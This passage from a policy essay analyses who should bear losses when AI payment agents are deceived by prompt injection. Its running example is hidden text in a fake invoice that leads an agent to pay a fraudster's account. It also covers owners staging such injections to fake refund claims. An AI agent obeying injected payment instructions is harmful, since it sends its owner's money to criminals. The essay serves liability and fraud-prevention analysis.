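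Banks can block agents, which is an easier way to avoid refunds than any they have with human customers. Several large US banks already block them, and having to refund agents' mistakes would give banks another reason to do so. Blocking prevents fraud, but customers lose a service they may want.

Banks can give AI agents limited access. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026, but users had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). UK banks also have less freedom than US banks to refuse regulated payment initiation services, so a UK refund rule would probably lead to more checks and less outright blocking.

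A refund rule that charged only banks could also make AI companies less careful. An owner who gets a refund within five business days has little reason to complain to the company that supplied the agent, or to switch to a safer agent. The rule would then encourage the bank to spend £4 on phone calls while letting the deploying company save £1 by not checking bank details. To avoid this, the bank would need a right to recover the refund from a company that failed to take a basic precaution.

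### Can banks protect someone else's agent?

Bank fraud systems model normal payments on how people pay. Freshfields (2026) notes that many of these systems raise an alert when a customer requests numerous payments in quick succession, because this often means a thief has taken over the account. An agent paying a month's bills may produce the same pattern.

Banks also know little about the agents themselves. Deloitte warns that even when a bank adopts another company's agent, it often cannot see when the model changes or how the agent decides to use its tools. A bank would know even less about an agent chosen by a customer.

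These objections show that a bank is badly placed to detect prompt injection, but it can still stop some of the resulting payments. It can compare the payee's name, delay a suspicious transfer and look for mule accounts without knowing anything about the model. Banks have also already taken on the security of customers' phones and browsers, which they do not control. They recognize customers' browsers, protect their own mobile apps from tampering and tie login details to a particular phone.

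Agents that identify themselves would make the bank's task easier. Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy that would show a business when a personal agent is acting for a customer.

None of this helps much against a dishonest shop with a genuine account, so the argument for bank refunds is much stronger for redirected payments than for payments to dishonest payees. But UK banks already refund people whom dishonest sellers deceive, so a rule that excluded agents would give some buyers less protection when they use an agent.

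### Updating a model

Public campaigns against "safe account" scams have taken years to change how people respond, and some people never hear the advice. A developer, however, can update a model for all its customers at once. If a £100,000 update protects a million agents, it costs 10p per agent, far less than teaching a million people to recognize the same trick.

The date of a loss is important. The first victim of a new trick may have been unlucky, but if the developer has known about the trick for three months and done nothing, its inaction contributed to later losses. A rule could give developers a fixed period to respond to a credible report, then make them bear a larger share of any losses after that period.

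Updating an agent can't fully protect it, because no known method prevents every prompt injection. A newer model can also do worse than the one it replaces, as Google's did when Louck and colleagues tested false claims about shoes. Ashfords notes that a model change can alter how an agent interprets its user's instructions. An owner who carefully tested an agent in March may be using one that behaves differently in April. It would be unfair to blame the owner for a weakness that the developer introduced without warning.

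### Is it careless to choose a weak model?

Braithwaite (2026) finds in *Gross Negligence in Bank Payments Law* that gross negligence is in practice the most relevant limit on a bank's duty to refund payments, but calls it a "slippery concept". A bank might argue that an owner who saved money by using an easily fooled model was grossly negligent.

This is hard to judge under Hand's test. If a safer model costs £40 more per year and cuts the chance of losing £960 from 10% to 1%, it saves an expected £86.40 and is worth buying. If it cuts the chance from 3% to 1%, it saves only £19.20, so a sensible owner might keep the cheaper model. Few owners know which figures apply to them, and testing models offers limited help because a model that resists one trap may fail against another. Even an owner who fails Hand's test might only have been careless, which is not enough to lose a refund.

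Disputes over bank cards offer a partial precedent. Coyle notes that giving someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN can make the resulting payments authorized, but that the Financial Ombudsman Service often sides with customers when the pattern of payments suggests fraud. The scope of access could matter similarly for agents. An owner who gave an agent £50,000 and no limits would have a weaker claim than one who allowed invoices up to £1,000.

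The seller's promises should matter too. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article, suggests that an agent developed for a particular field should meet a higher standard there than a general-purpose agent. A small business that buys a product sold for paying invoices can reasonably expect it to handle fake ones. An owner who ignored a specific warning that an old version was unsafe for payments would be harder to excuse.

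### Logs as evidence

Human victims have to reconstruct a scam from memory and whatever messages they kept, but an agent can keep a timestamped record of what it read and did at each step, as Pinsent Masons recommends.

Investigators can also rerun an agent's decision, which they cannot do with a person. Suppose an investigator sends the same email to the same version of the invoice agent 100 times, and the agent pays J. Mason 60 times. If the investigator then removes the hidden text and the agent never pays J. Mason in another 100 attempts, that is good evidence that the text caused the payment. But the test requires the original model and settings, so it may become impossible once the developer retires that model.

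Good records make it reasonable to expect more of the company that keeps them. If the deploying company cannot produce its logs, an ombudsman could presume that it skipped the check on new bank details. Otherwise, a company might benefit from keeping poor records. But Ashfords warns that detailed logs can reveal a customer's spending habits, commercial relationships and financial difficulties, so companies should not keep everything forever.

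Even complete records do not decide who pays, because a court or regulator would still need a rule that assigned the loss.

### Faked claims

An owner could write the hidden text themselves. For example, the owner sends a fake invoice from a new email address, and the agent pays £960 to a friend's account. The owner claims a refund and receives £860 after the £100 excess. The friend returns the £960, and the two are £860 better off.

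People can also pretend that a criminal deceived them, and UK firms confirmed that this happened in 0.5% of claims by value. But faking the deception of an agent could be easier, because the owner does not have to invent a story about being persuaded and can test different texts on the agent until one works. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that agents could also automate refund abuse by repeatedly buying something, complaining and collecting the refund. It adds that customers might blame their agent when they claim that a payment was unauthorized.

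Logs help only if the owner could not have altered them, so records from the deploying company or the email provider are more reliable than a file on the owner's computer. The bank can also look for links between the owner and the person who received the money. If the same hidden text reached 50 unrelated businesses, it probably came from an outside fraudster. Text that reached only one business is more suspicious, but outside invoice fraudsters also target specific businesses.

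The UK rule already denies refunds to customers who take part in a fraud. It would be reasonable to investigate claims about agents more closely, especially repeated ones, but not to deny honest owners refunds because others might cheat.

### When agents fail together

A criminal who calls 10,000 people has to persuade each of them separately. If 10,000 agents run on the same model, one text might deceive them all. This difference can make agent fraud much harder to insure, even if the average loss is the same.

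Take 10,000 agents, each with £300 at risk and a 1% chance of being deceived in a given year. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × £300 = £30,000. If the agents fail independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far the loss typically strays from its average, is

£300 × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ £3,000

In most years the total will therefore be between £27,000 and £33,000. If the agents all fail together or not at all, there is a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing £3 million. The table adds a case in which the agents are divided equally among ten models. All the agents on one model fail together, but the models fail independently. The last column gives the reserve that would have at least a 99.5% chance of covering the year's losses.

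| How agents fail | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Chance of any loss | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | £30,000 | £3,000 | Almost 100% | £38,000 |
| In ten groups of 1,000 | £30,000 | £94,000 | 9.6% | £300,000 |
| All together | £30,000 | £298,000 | 1% | £3,000,000 |

If the correlation between any two agents' failures is ρ, the standard deviation is √(1 + 9,999ρ) times its value for independent failures. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it about tenfold, to roughly £30,000.

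Real cases lie between all agents failing together and each failing independently. Zscaler's fake license key fooled only some models. GPT-4o was deceived by Louck's listing in some trials but not others, so even agents on the same model do not always fail together. The criminal also has to get the text to every agent. But agents that use different models can still share an email filter, a payment tool or a supplier database. Deloitte warns that agents dealing with each other can also spread errors across systems before a human supervisor notices.

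The UK's £85,000 maximum refund would not reduce the refunds for a £3 million loss made up of £300 claims. The £100 excess would reduce them to £2 million, leaving each owner with £100 of the loss. A £1 million limit on refunds for a single incident would protect the payment firms, but each owner would get back only £100, through no fault of their own. Limiting the loss itself would be better. Cutting the amount at risk in each agent to £100 would reduce the worst case to £1 million, and an automatic pause could reduce it further. If the deploying company stopped every agent after 50 of them had paid £300 each to the same new account, the loss would be £15,000, provided the pause took effect before more payments went out. Criminals could respond by using many accounts, so the company should also look for the same text in different emails.

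If money held in reserve costs 5% a year, covering independent failures costs about £32,000 a year, or £3.20 per agent, including the expected loss. Covering the failure of all the agents together costs £180,000, or £18 per agent, although the expected loss is the same. An insurer that also covered unrelated risks could charge less because it would not need a separate £3 million reserve, but it would still want to know how many of its customers used the same model.

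Correlation also affects who should bear the loss. If a developer's model fails in the ten-model example, the developer faces the whole £300,000. If the owners are spread evenly among ten banks, each bank faces only £30,000. The banks are therefore better able to absorb the loss, although the developer may be better able to prevent it. Having the banks pay first and recover part of the money from the developer would keep some of both advantages, but a small developer might go bankrupt before paying its share.

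*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes making the person or company behind an agent liable at first, then gradually moving to compulsory insurance and cryptocurrency collateral. Collateral would guarantee that money was available, but fully covering the 10,000 agents would tie up £3 million. This would be wasteful if the agents failed independently and together lost only about £30,000 a year.

### Customers, developers or contracts

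The simplest alternative to mandatory refunds is to make customers bear the loss, as several large US banks already do in their contracts. Customers choose the agent, decide how much access to give it and benefit from the time it saves. If banks paid, customers who never used an agent might help cover the cost through higher fees.

This view is reasonable for risks that customers can control, such as setting no spending limit, but the banks' terms go further. Under its November 2026 user agreement, Citi (2026) treats a payment as authorized even if an outside agent leaks the customer's login details and another person uses them. Few customers could prevent that leak. That section of the agreement does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides, so customers may be better protected if they use the bank's own agent. Public pressure could change the banks' position. Digital Transactions (2026),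 a payments magazine, notes that earlier disputes over refunds for APP fraud and for scams on Zelle, a US bank transfer service, shifted expectations about banks' responsibility.

Others would place more of the loss on developers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that the companies behind agents should be responsible for their products, and warns that treating software as an independent agent would help those companies limit their liability. *How to Count AIs* (2026) partly disagrees, arguing that the law should identify the humans behind each agent but also be able to hold agents themselves accountable, because their goals may not match their owners'. Holding an agent accountable might matter if a future agent had its own assets, but the invoice agent has none, so it would not return the £960.

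*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports two legal grounds that scholars have suggested for holding developers liable. Under product liability, a developer could have to pay for harm caused by a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, a court could make it give up profits gained unfairly at others' expense. Both could encourage safer design, but neither fits a stolen payment well. The developer does not receive the £960, so there may be little profit to recover. Coyle notes that the UK's no-fault product liability mostly covers physical goods. The EU's revised directive, which member states had to implement by December 2026, extends to software but excludes purely financial losses like this one.

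*Governing AI Agents* cites the legal scholar Miriam Buiten's argument that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control over an autonomous system. A developer can make a model more resistant to hidden text, but an owner can still connect it to an account that has no list of approved payees.

A third view is that contracts should settle the matter. Ashfords thinks a low-value shopping assistant and a system managing a company's cash should have different controls, and that the companies involved should agree in advance who monitors the agent, keeps the records and bears losses. Contracts can handle differences between agents better than one rule for all of them. But Ashfords also warns that every company may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, leaving the customer with nobody to claim from.

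Contracts work better between companies than between a company and its customers. A bank and an AI provider can negotiate over a £300,000 risk, test each other's systems and buy insurance. The owner of a microbusiness can only accept the standard terms or do without the agent. A mandatory refund would protect the owner from a bad bargain and still let the companies agree how to share its cost.
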